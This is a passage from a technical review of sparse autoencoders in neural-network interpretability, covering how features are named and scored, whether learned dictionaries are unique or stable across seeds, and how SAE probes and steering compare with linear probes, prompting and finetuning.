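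The test items can also reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of SAE features. The site had cropped most activating passages so that the strongest activation fell on the middle word. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked, without reading the description, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the description.

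Chen had to reconstruct which words were marked, and the middle-word rule's lead is much less certain if the marks on inactive passages were placed differently. But a rule that only counted the marks, regardless of position, still reached 0.969. The language models may not have been using the shortcut, since they rarely made the same mistake on the few items the middle-word rule got wrong, but a high score on this test is still poor evidence that a description is right.

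Chen recommends reporting each score beside the score of the best rule that ignores the description, and checking that shuffled descriptions do worse. On ordinary text cut at random points, one scorer's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 using the right descriptions and 0.013 using shuffled ones. The first correlation is modest, but it clearly depends on the description. The shuffling test can't show that a feature reflects something the network learned, since SAEs trained on networks with random weights can also score well.

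Newer tests use harder negative examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes passages where the feature is off but another feature with a similar atom is on. It also has two language models test each other's descriptions, so that neither scores its own. De Santis and colleagues treat a name as "only a hypothesis" and relabel images with it before building a bottleneck.

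### When no word fits

Automatic naming works well for concepts that are unnamed only in the first two senses, because a word for them exists. When there is no word, the naming model still returns a name. Rao and colleagues created this situation by deleting "bridge" from their list. Two units that had both been called "bridge" were then named "prague", a city with a prominent arch bridge, and "lisbon", a city with a prominent suspension bridge. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each unit got a better name than "bridge".

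A user who saw only the label "prague" might conclude that the unit detects a city. When labels come from a list of words, a feature for something without a name gets a related word like this one. A language model can instead combine words into a longer description, as Olah and colleagues did for their high-low frequency detectors. If the description misses the property, its score should be low.

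Features that represent nothing in particular also get low scores. In Rao and colleagues' user study, the units whose atoms were furthest from any word also had the images with the least in common, so many of them were probably meaningless. But the naming strategy can also cause a low score. Of the 512 face features that Meissen and colleagues named, 114 scored above 75% with only one of two strategies, so they would have looked uninterpretable if only the other had been used. Another 281 did not score above 75% with either. That SAE had half as many units as the activation has dimensions, so some of these 281 may combine several properties.

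A description based on the text that activates a feature may also miss the feature's effect on what the model writes. Paulo and colleagues found a feature with a detection score of 0.6 and no simple pattern in the text that activates it. When they increased its activity, the model produced words related to reputation. They therefore propose testing some descriptions by increasing the feature's activity, letting the model write, and measuring how much easier the new text makes it to guess the description. Comparisons should use interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make any model repeat itself in a way that is easy to describe.

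*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, by Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), applies a similar test to 65,536 units of an SAE for CLIP. They named each unit with CLIP-Dissect, then set it to a fixed value while the vision-language model LLaVA described a blank white image in one word, and compared that word with the unit's name. About 25% of the units had a below-average naming score but an above-average match between LLaVA's word and the unit's name, so a low naming score doesn't mean a unit has no effect.

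However, this test can't find a concept that has no word, because both the name and LLaVA's answer are words. A unit for such a concept would probably fall among the 36% that were below average on both measures, along with the meaningless units.

A better test would leave out the name, show people ten photographs that activate the feature, and ask them to sort forty new ones, half of which also activate it. If they sort 36 correctly from the examples but only 22 when given the description instead, the feature responds to something that people can see but the description doesn't capture. They can then try to describe it themselves, or invent a word for it.

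If they can't sort the photographs either, the feature may be meaningless, or it may respond to something people don't notice. A feature that helps separate two species of gull in new photographs at least carries information about them. But that information could be a mixture of several properties, or a difference between the cameras used for each species. The user would need to vary one property at a time to find out.

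## Whether the discovered directions are the model's own concepts

Even a feature with a well-tested name may not be a unit that the model uses. The same activations can be split into features in many ways, and an SAE returns only one of them. Researchers call this problem non-identifiability, because the data don't determine which dictionary is right.

If a matrix *Z* holds the codes for a set of photographs, the reconstruction is *ZD*. For any invertible matrix *R*,

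*ZD* = (*ZR*⁻¹)(*RD*)

so the dictionary *RD* gives exactly the same reconstruction with different codes. Most of these alternatives need dense or negative codes, and the sparsity penalty is supposed to rule them out. But the sparsest dictionary isn't always the one with a single atom per concept.

### An atom for a combination

Suppose a model represents two concepts along perpendicular unit vectors *e*₁ and *e*₂, and its activations are always *e*₁, *e*₂ or *e*₁ + *e*₂. One dictionary has an atom for each concept. Another has those two atoms and a third for the combination, (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/√2.

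| Activation | Codes, two atoms | L1 cost | Codes, three atoms | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| *e*₂ | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| *e*₁ + *e*₂ | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. The extra atom cuts the L1 penalty on the third activation from 2 to 1.41 and its number of active units from 2 to 1, so the sparsity penalty favors an atom for the combination. The same arithmetic explains feature absorption, where being a crow implied having black wings. In this example, the penalty favors merging the two concepts even though neither implies the other.

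An SAE has a limited number of atoms, so an atom used for a combination of concepts is unavailable for a concept that doesn't have one yet. Under the L1 loss with *λ* = 0.2, giving an atom to a new perpendicular concept of size 1 lowers the loss by 0.81 each time that concept occurs, while giving it to the combination lowers the loss by about 0.11 each time the combination occurs. Using the atom for the combination therefore lowers the total loss more if the combination is more than about 7.6 times as common as the new concept. A rare trait that nobody has named could thus go without an atom because two familiar traits often occur together.

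*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with objects that come in three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six atoms, one for each colour and shape, and represent each object with two of them. A larger SAE can learn nine atoms, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and represent each object with one.

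"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" examines whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a list that is unique, complete and made of parts that don't break down further. Its test for completeness adds features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. The smaller SAE's reconstruction should improve if it lacked the information in those features, and get worse if it already had that information, because the same property would then count twice. The test covered eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 units each, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

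In GPT-2, some features from the larger SAE captured information that the smaller SAE had missed. Features whose atoms had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every atom in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction when added to it. Many of the others were closer variants of existing features, and some resembled several of the smaller SAE's features at once, as a "blue square" feature would resemble features for "blue" and "square".

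Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first to see whether such features break down further. The second SAE split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This makes it hard to call the larger dictionary's features basic units, although "Einstein" is a good concept to a person. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

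### Different seeds, different features

Non-identifiability is more of a problem because training does not always produce the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 units and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

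An SAE's units have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the atoms. A unit counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. 42% of the units met this standard. For SAEs with 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

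The share of an SAE's units with no counterpart in other SAEs falls only slowly as more SAEs are trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's units still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active units, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which partly explains why earlier studies of smaller L1-trained SAEs found over 90% agreement.

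The unshared units had lower naming scores on average, but many were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its name had a detection score of 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only about 0.10 to it and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. So a single training run can miss an interpretable feature, and a concept's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

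Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but does not list the features the model truly uses. Their results also fit a less pessimistic explanation, that the model has far more concepts than one dictionary can hold and each run finds a different subset.

### Concepts that curve

Circular concepts, such as the days of the week, may cause some of the disagreement. Suppose one SAE covers a circle with atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with atoms at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild every point on the circle from at most two atoms. But the closest atoms in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by the 0.7 standard the two SAEs have no atoms in common.

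Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that this could account for much of the instability. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface in activation space. They found manifolds for days, years, ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved activations step by step from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. The model therefore seems to use the manifold, so the manifold is a better candidate for one of the model's own units than any single atom on it.

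An SAE could represent a manifold compactly, with a small group of atoms that are all active for every point on it, or shatter it, with a separate atom for each region. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE, including TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, and kept those that explained over 85% of the variance. On average, reconstructing a manifold took many more atoms than the manifold had dimensions. The atoms overlapped and partly repeated one another, which the researchers call dilution. On the manifold of calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some features that tracked the last digit, turning on once every ten years, and others that tracked the decade.

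To regroup the atoms, Bhalla and colleagues fitted a model from physics, the Ising model, to the record of which units were on together:

*p*(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is 1 when unit *i* is on and −1 when it is off, and *h*ᵢ accounts for how often it is on. *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if units *i* and *j* tend to turn on together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for the other units. A group with strong links of either sign may belong to one manifold. In a comparison on colours, days and temperature, these links separated the groups clearly, but similarity between atoms did not.

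The method also found a group Bhalla and colleagues hadn't been looking for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. English has words for this concept, so it isn't unnamed in the third sense, but nobody had supplied it. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

### Better algorithms

Training on the encoder's mistakes may be part of the reason that different runs learn different dictionaries. In the earlier example with three atoms in a plane, the encoder missed a concept that a slower search would have found. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tested SAEs on artificial activations of 768 numbers, each built from about 60 known atoms on average. The table gives the average cosine similarity between learned and true atoms when all atoms were equally common.

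| True atoms | L1-trained SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Earlier studies on artificial data had reported both successes and failures, and the table suggests why. In the last row, the TopK SAE still explained 40% of the variance with atoms that barely matched the true ones. Recovery also got worse when some atoms were much more common than others, as is the case for concepts in real data.

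Recomputing the codes with a slower search, while keeping the learned atoms fixed, helped a lot when the atoms were nearly right but hardly at all when they were wrong. Choi and colleagues therefore use the slower search throughout training in their method, ConSDL. It finds codes for each input separately, refits them to undo shrinkage, and penalises pairs of atoms that are active together and point in almost the same direction. ConSDL recovered the true atoms and codes almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings.

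For real models, which have no known dictionary to check against, Choi and colleagues measured agreement between runs with different random seeds. ConSDL improved agreement by 17.6% for atoms and 35.9% for codes compared with the average of six SAE methods. But its search requires more computation per input and, as Bricken and colleagues warned, may find structure that the network can't access.

The archetypal SAE, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, improves agreement by restricting where the atoms can go. According to Choi and colleagues, each atom must lie in the convex hull of the activations, so it is a weighted average of real activations. This keeps atoms close to the data but doesn't determine which decomposition is right. In the example above, *e*₁ + *e*₂ is itself an activation, so the rule allows an atom for the combination. The rule can also exclude a correct atom. If "black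 wings" appears only with "bird", no weighted average of activations contains "black wings" without "bird".

For methods of this kind, agreement between seeds is useful evidence that the directions are correct, but it isn't proof. In the artificial tests, agreement had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true atoms. However, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, gives the same directions every time, whether or not they match any concept.

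### When the answer is unique

Under some conditions, mathematics guarantees a single answer. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, derive a classic result of this type. If activations are exact sums of atoms with at most *s* active at a time, the dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its atoms, provided that

spark(*D*) > 2*s*

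The spark is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning one is a weighted sum of the others. The factor of 2 appears because if two explanations of the same activation each used at most *s* atoms, subtracting one from the other would leave at most 2*s* atoms whose weighted sum is zero.

The concepts must also occur in every combination of up to *s*, in freely varying amounts. The example with *e*₁ and *e*₂ doesn't meet this condition, because each concept is either absent or present in an amount of exactly 1. If the amounts varied, the combination atom could fit an activation by itself only when both amounts were equal, and other activations containing both concepts would still need two atoms. An L1 penalty would still favour the combination atom, since it reduces the penalty on 2*e*₁ + *e*₂ from 3 to 2.41, but the theorem assumes a strict limit on the number of active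 atoms rather than an L1 penalty.

Squires and Ravikumar note that ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce the condition on the spark, though users can check for identifiability afterwards. A dictionary that contains *e*₁, *e*₂ and their combination, such as "blue", "square" and "blue square", has a spark of at most 3, so the guarantee would cover it only if one atom were active at a time.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model's activations are sparse sums of basic, "atomic" features, and prove that any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many atoms for some inputs. Their informal example is a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree by itself, which takes "sidewalktree"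 plus another word for "no sidewalk".

A real SAE is probably too small to hold every atomic feature. For an SAE with *m* atoms, trained with a suitable limit on active units, they show that it still recovers feature *i* if

*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* × *T*(*m*)

where *p*ᵢ is how often the feature is present, *T*(*m*) adds up the frequencies of all features outside the *m* most common, and *C* is a constant. This requires that no feature always comes with another, although a separate theorem covers some hierarchies. Common features should therefore reappear in every larger SAE, while rare ones have no such guarantee.

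The tests used two text embedding models, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 units. About 70% of the atoms in the SAEs with 4,096 units had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their atoms, compared with at most 15% for PCA. A feature for words beginning with "a" became harder to find as the SAEs grew, then easier again at the largest sizes. This dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use more units per input, so too strict a limit on active units may cause some feature splitting.

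These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's, although the numbers look much better. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 atoms, or roughly 2% of the largest dictionary. A dictionary can have a stable core of common features and many rarer ones that change from run to run. The models also differ, since Peng, Kleinberg and Garg used embeddings of whole texts and Paulo and Belrose used activations from inside language models. Someone looking for concepts that nobody has named may be most interested in the rarer features, for which the evidence of stability is weakest.

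### Checking an SAE against named directions

A user who doesn't know the true dictionary may still know some concepts it should contain. Rocchi and colleagues base a test on such knowledge by comparing an SAE with a concept bottleneck trained on the same activations. Both methods learn a list of directions and give each photograph a non-negative amount of each one. These amounts are called codes in the SAE and concept scores in the bottleneck, where a sigmoid keeps them above zero.

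The concept cone of a dictionary is the set of all vectors that its directions can produce in non-negative amounts:

cone(*D*) = all vectors *α*₁*d*₁ + … + *α*ₘ*d*ₘ with every *α*ᵢ ≥ 0

The SAE can recover a named direction exactly if that direction lies inside the SAE's cone. With atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. The named direction (0.8, 0.6) lies inside it, but (0.8, −0.6) lies outside, and the closest point in the cone is (0.8, 0).

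Rocchi and colleagues look for the best approximation to each named direction *q*ᵢ, with a penalty for using many atoms, and compute

coverage = Σ |approximation of *q*ᵢ|² / Σ |*q*ᵢ|²

Without the penalty, the two directions above would give (1 + 0.64)/2 = 0.82. Adding an atom for the combination of (1, 0) and (0, 1) would leave the cone exactly as it was, so unpenalised coverage can't tell those two dictionaries apart. They therefore use several other measures too:

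- Geometric alignment finds each atom's strongest correlation with any named direction, ignoring its sign, and averages over all the atoms.
- Activation alignment does the same with the SAE's codes and the bottleneck's concept scores across the photographs.
- *R*² is the share of the variation in the concept scores that a linear map can predict from the SAE's codes.
- Top-20 F1 translates each photograph's 20 most active features into the named concepts they correlate with best, then compares these with the 20 highest-scoring concepts.

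Coverage and geometric alignment both compare directions for measuring with directions for adding, so even correct atoms may not match the bottleneck's rows exactly.

The experiments used three image encoders, with SAEs trained on the bird photographs and on ImageNet. Rocchi and colleagues included an untrained SAE with random weights as a check, because such SAEs can do well in automatic naming tests. This is probably because even a random direction picks out photographs with similar activations, and these often have something in common that can be described. The table shows the results for TopK SAEs on DINOv2, averaged over three seeds. "Alignment" is the mean of the geometric and activation measures.

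| Data | SAE | Coverage | *R*² | Top-20 F1 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Trained | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Birds | Random | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet | Trained | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The random SAE has much better coverage. Its directions point every way, so their cone is very wide, just as three atoms 120 degrees apart can produce any vector in the plane with nonnegative weights. High coverage alone is therefore nearly useless as evidence. The other measures favour the trained SAE, clearly on ImageNet but only modestly on the birds, where random units already predict most of the variation in the concept scores. Random words worked surprisingly well as bottleneck concepts for a similar reason.

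Of the six kinds of SAE compared, those with an L1 penalty and those with JumpReLU had the best coverage (about 0.75) and *R*² (about 0.94) on DINOv2's bird activations. The coverage is hardly better than the random SAE's 0.74, so the *R*² is the more convincing result. Archetypal SAEs had a slightly higher F1 than TopK SAEs, 0.125 against 0.124, but the difference is well within the variation between seeds.

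Rocchi and colleagues also varied the settings of the TopK SAEs. Larger dictionaries improved coverage and *R*² but slightly lowered alignment and F1, and an expansion factor of about 2 gave the best balance. Allowing more active units improved coverage, *R*² and F1 but lowered geometric alignment. They report a best range of roughly 0.01–0.05% of units, but that would be about two active units at most in a dictionary of 4,096, so they probably mean fractions of 0.01–0.05, or 41 to 205 units.

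These settings are best for recovering concepts people have already named, but may not suit a search for new ones. Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries capture information that smaller ones miss. A rare trait like the pale ring around a bird's eye may need a dictionary much larger than twice the length of the activation.

Finding new concepts can even lower an SAE's alignment scores, because the scores average over all its atoms. Suppose 112 of an SAE's 1,000 atoms match the named bird traits perfectly. The other 888 represent real concepts that nobody labelled, and each has a correlation of 0.1 with the nearest named direction. The SAE's geometric alignment would be only 0.20. Replacing those 888 atoms with meaningless directions that had the same correlations would leave the score unchanged.

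Rocchi and colleagues accept that a bottleneck is only a partial reference, limited by its vocabulary and annotations. Agreement with named concepts can show that an SAE has found some sensible directions, but not whether the unnamed ones are sensible. Parisini and colleagues object that the comparison also doesn't test whether a direction matters for the outcome. A user can check an unnamed direction by seeing whether it reappears when the SAE is trained with another seed, and then whether it helps predict the outcome on photographs that weren't used to find it.

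## Tests on concepts known in advance

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE against, so some researchers test SAEs on practical tasks. They name a concept, then compare how well SAEs and simpler methods detect it in text or make a language model write about it. If SAE features match the model's own concepts, they should be useful for both tasks.

### Detection on 113 datasets

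In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets of texts with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. Their classifiers mostly used the activation of the language model Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text.

They tried five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, ranging from logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) to small neural networks. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average codes differed most between "yes" and "no" training texts, then ran logistic regression on those codes. The SAEs had between 16,000 and 1 million features.

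Anyone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will probably find some that beat the baselines by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated two users who picked the method with the best AUC on validation data, only one of whom could choose SAE probes. They then scored each choice on separate test data. With up to 1,024 training examples, the user with access to SAE probes chose one on 14 of the 113 datasets and had a slightly lower average test AUC than the other user.

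Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help when training data are poor, where an advantage seemed more likely. Access to SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance when they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, or the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because this makes the validation labels unreliable too, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe was no better on average.

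SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in their French translations. The feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all, although its automatic description was simply "mentions of living rooms".

An earlier experiment at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It took each feature's highest code across all the tokens of a text, which helps when the evidence isn't at the end. On 60 of the datasets, this raised the share on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline was still using only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore trained a probe that learns which tokens to use:

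score = Σ *w*ₜ(*a*ₜ · *v*), with *w*ₜ proportional to exp(*a*ₜ · *q*)

Here *a*ₜ is the activation at token *t*, *q* determines how much weight each token gets, and *v* is the direction that measures the concept. With this probe among the baselines, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a commentary on the same project, describes this as a recurring pattern in which SAE results looked promising until the researchers built a stronger baseline.

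One result did favour the SAE. CoLA is a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a vote among three language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of its labels. On the sentences where the vote and the label differed, a single SAE feature matched the vote more often than logistic regression did. But the two had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the sentences CoLA had labelled correctly. The feature is useful for finding mislabelled sentences, though logistic regression could find them too.

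### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on two sizes of Gemma 2. Its concepts, 500 per layer, came from automatic descriptions of SAE features, and GPT-4o-mini wrote texts containing each one. The supervised methods were trained on 144 examples per concept, half of which did not contain the concept. The detection test also included harder negative examples, which used a related word in a different sense.

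For steering, each method had to make the model include the concept while answering an unrelated instruction. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (*c*), for following the instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. Any rating of 0 makes the whole score 0, so an answer that endlessly repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" scores 0.

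The table gives averages over two layers of each model. LoRA finetunes a model by training a small number of extra weights. "Difference of means" uses the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for both tasks together.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
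| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Most of the SAE's shortfall in detecting concepts comes from using the wrong feature. Choosing a feature with the labelled examples raises the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the linear probe's. Wu and colleagues accept that poor automatic descriptions partly explain the SAE's low scores. Still, a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, so even a well-chosen feature hardly improved on a method that doesn't use the model's activations.

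In steering, though, the linear probe did worse than the SAE, and choosing the SAE feature by its detection accuracy didn't improve steering. This fits the earlier point that the best direction for measuring a concept may not be the best one to add. ReFT-r1 partly avoids the problem because its training includes steering.

### Why SAE features tend to detect less

Neither step of an SAE, from the activation *a* to the codes *z* or from the codes to the reconstruction *â*, can add information about a concept *c*. In terms of mutual information,

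*I*(*c*; *â*) ≤ *I*(*c*; *z*) ≤ *I*(*c*; *a*)

Peng and colleagues attribute the negative detection results to this loss of information. The SAE may have dropped the concept altogether, as with the pale eye ring, and a probe that uses only 16 features discards more information.

An SAE probe can still do better than a linear probe on the activation, because a linear probe can't use all the information in an activation. Suppose an activation is a single number *u*, and a concept is present when *u* is far from zero in either direction. No linear probe on *u* can detect it. An SAE with atoms 1 and −1 has the codes max(*u*, 0) and max(−*u*, 0). These contain no more information than *u*, but they add up to its distance from zero, so a linear probe on the codes can detect the concept perfectly.

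SAE codes could also help when labels are scarce and an ordinary probe can fit the training examples by chance. If one feature already matches the concept, the user only has to find it.

But finding the right unit also takes labels. If a dictionary had 16,000 units, each on in a random 10% of texts, and the user had three "yes" and three "no" examples, each unit would have a 0.07% chance (0.1³ × 0.9³) of matching all six labels by accident. About 12 units would match this way, and the user couldn't tell them from the right one. With ten examples of each kind, an accidental match would be very unlikely, but by then an ordinary probe may also work well. This may partly explain why Kantamneni and colleagues found no average benefit even with very small training sets.

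### Google DeepMind's decision

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said it was giving lower priority to basic SAE research. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that the team had invested heavily in SAEs and wanted to know whether they could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't.

They trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some requests included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's safety training, and the jailbreaks used in testing differed from those used in training. They also included harmless prompts that contain harmful text, such as a request to count the words in a harmful passage. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to generalise better, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

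A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC above 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples well. About 20 features were enough to fit them, but the resulting probe did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Further SAE training on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also measured how much information the reconstruction loses by training linear probes on it instead of on the original activations. The probes' AUC fell by 0.0018 on prompts like those in training, but by 0.048 on new kinds of prompts. Testing only on familiar prompts can therefore greatly understate the loss.

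They say that these results alone wouldn't have changed their plans. They also cite Kantamneni and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and a third study in which SAEs did poorly at removing dangerous knowledge from a model. The few clear successes were mostly in niche settings. They argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat the baselines. They add that features can be noisy or absorb one another, and doubt that all such faults can be fixed.

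That's a reasonable basis for deciding what to work on, but it's weaker evidence about what SAEs can find. Smith and colleagues themselves became unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on this task. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, and a sparse probe may select features that reflect accidental patterns as readily as relevant features.

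The comparison also slightly understates the SAE's usefulness. Only the harmless training examples included questions, so an SAE feature that responds to question marks was among the best at separating the examples. The team removed such differences before training the probes, so the linear probe benefited from the SAE's findings. The team kept using SAEs for this kind of debugging, though Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in their own datasets by looking at the texts that most activated an ordinary probe.

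### Choosing better features to steer

Steering with an SAE can be improved considerably by choosing features for what they do to the model's output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, first use the model's output weights to list the 20 words that a feature's atom most promotes. They then increase the feature strongly while the model continues a neutral phrase. If *r* is the rank of the listed word that the model now finds most likely, *p* is its probability and *V* is the size of the vocabulary, the feature's output score is approximately

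output score = (1 − *r*/*V*) × *p*

One feature responded strongly to the word "primary" but had an output score near zero. Increasing it had no useful effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school". Another feature had an output score of 0.81 for words like "hair", and increasing it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Few features both respond to a word in the input and promote it in the output, which helps explain why Wu and colleagues did not get better steering when they chose features by detection accuracy.

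On the AxBench concepts for Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. These gains, from Arad and colleagues' own rerun, are about 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to Wu and colleagues' lower scores of 0.191 and 0.140. The filtered averages leave out every concept whose feature fell below the cutoff, while the averages for LoRA (0.602 and 0.580) include all the concepts.

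In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) match SAE features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", instead of naming the features without supervision. They keep the 50 best matches that pass further checks, including a minimum output score, and tune the steering strength separately for each feature. On several of the site's forums, features chosen and tuned this way steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still less well than prompting.

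Removing the output score made only a modest difference, so features that detect a tag well often also promote it. This is hard to reconcile with Arad and colleagues' claim that what activates a feature is a poor guide to how well it steers. The extra labels may matter more than the output score, since a correctly named feature is easier to judge fairly. But the method keeps the tags that the SAE represents well, so, like filtering, it may not cover the particular concept someone starts with.

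*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) also uses a probe to choose features. It reports that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering, and that features close to a probe's direction tend to steer about as well as one another. Adding these nearby features may recover a concept that the SAE has split among several units.

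Jørgensen and Hansen tested Gemma 2, the same 2024 model family that Wu and colleagues used, so their results don't show that SAEs would do better on newer models. Newer SAE designs may not help much. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found that detection improved slightly with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Cost, and the baseline to beat

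Cost is another argument for SAEs, and Peng and colleagues note that SAE results on known concepts look better when researchers account for it. One dictionary can serve many concepts, whereas a supervised method needs examples of each. But those examples have become cheap. Wu and colleagues generated them for less than $0.00006 each, so 144 cost less than a cent. They conclude that supervised directions can cover as many concepts as an SAE at a lower cost, although they took their list of concepts from SAE descriptions.

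Supervised detection can also be improved. Goldberg and colleagues' supervised detectors, which used only the most extreme token scores, got F1 scores of 0.64, 0.70 and 0.45 on three text datasets, compared with 0.29, 0.51 and 0.25 for prompting. A supervised probe is therefore the baseline to beat for detecting a concept that people can label, and prompting or finetuning is the baseline for steering. Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that these results don't test the main use of SAEs, which is finding unknown concepts.

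## Tests on discovering concepts nobody specified

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs have done badly on tasks where the concept is an input and well on tasks where it is an output. In detection and steering, the user supplies the concept and the method acts on it. In discovery, the user supplies a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and the method returns a concept.

They point out that an SAE loses information and also faces strong competition from prompting in steering, because training has already made language models good at following an instruction to mention something. But a probe trained on one label doesn't provide a list of other concepts that might matter. An SAE's dictionary is such a list, and it covers many concepts while still being short enough to search.

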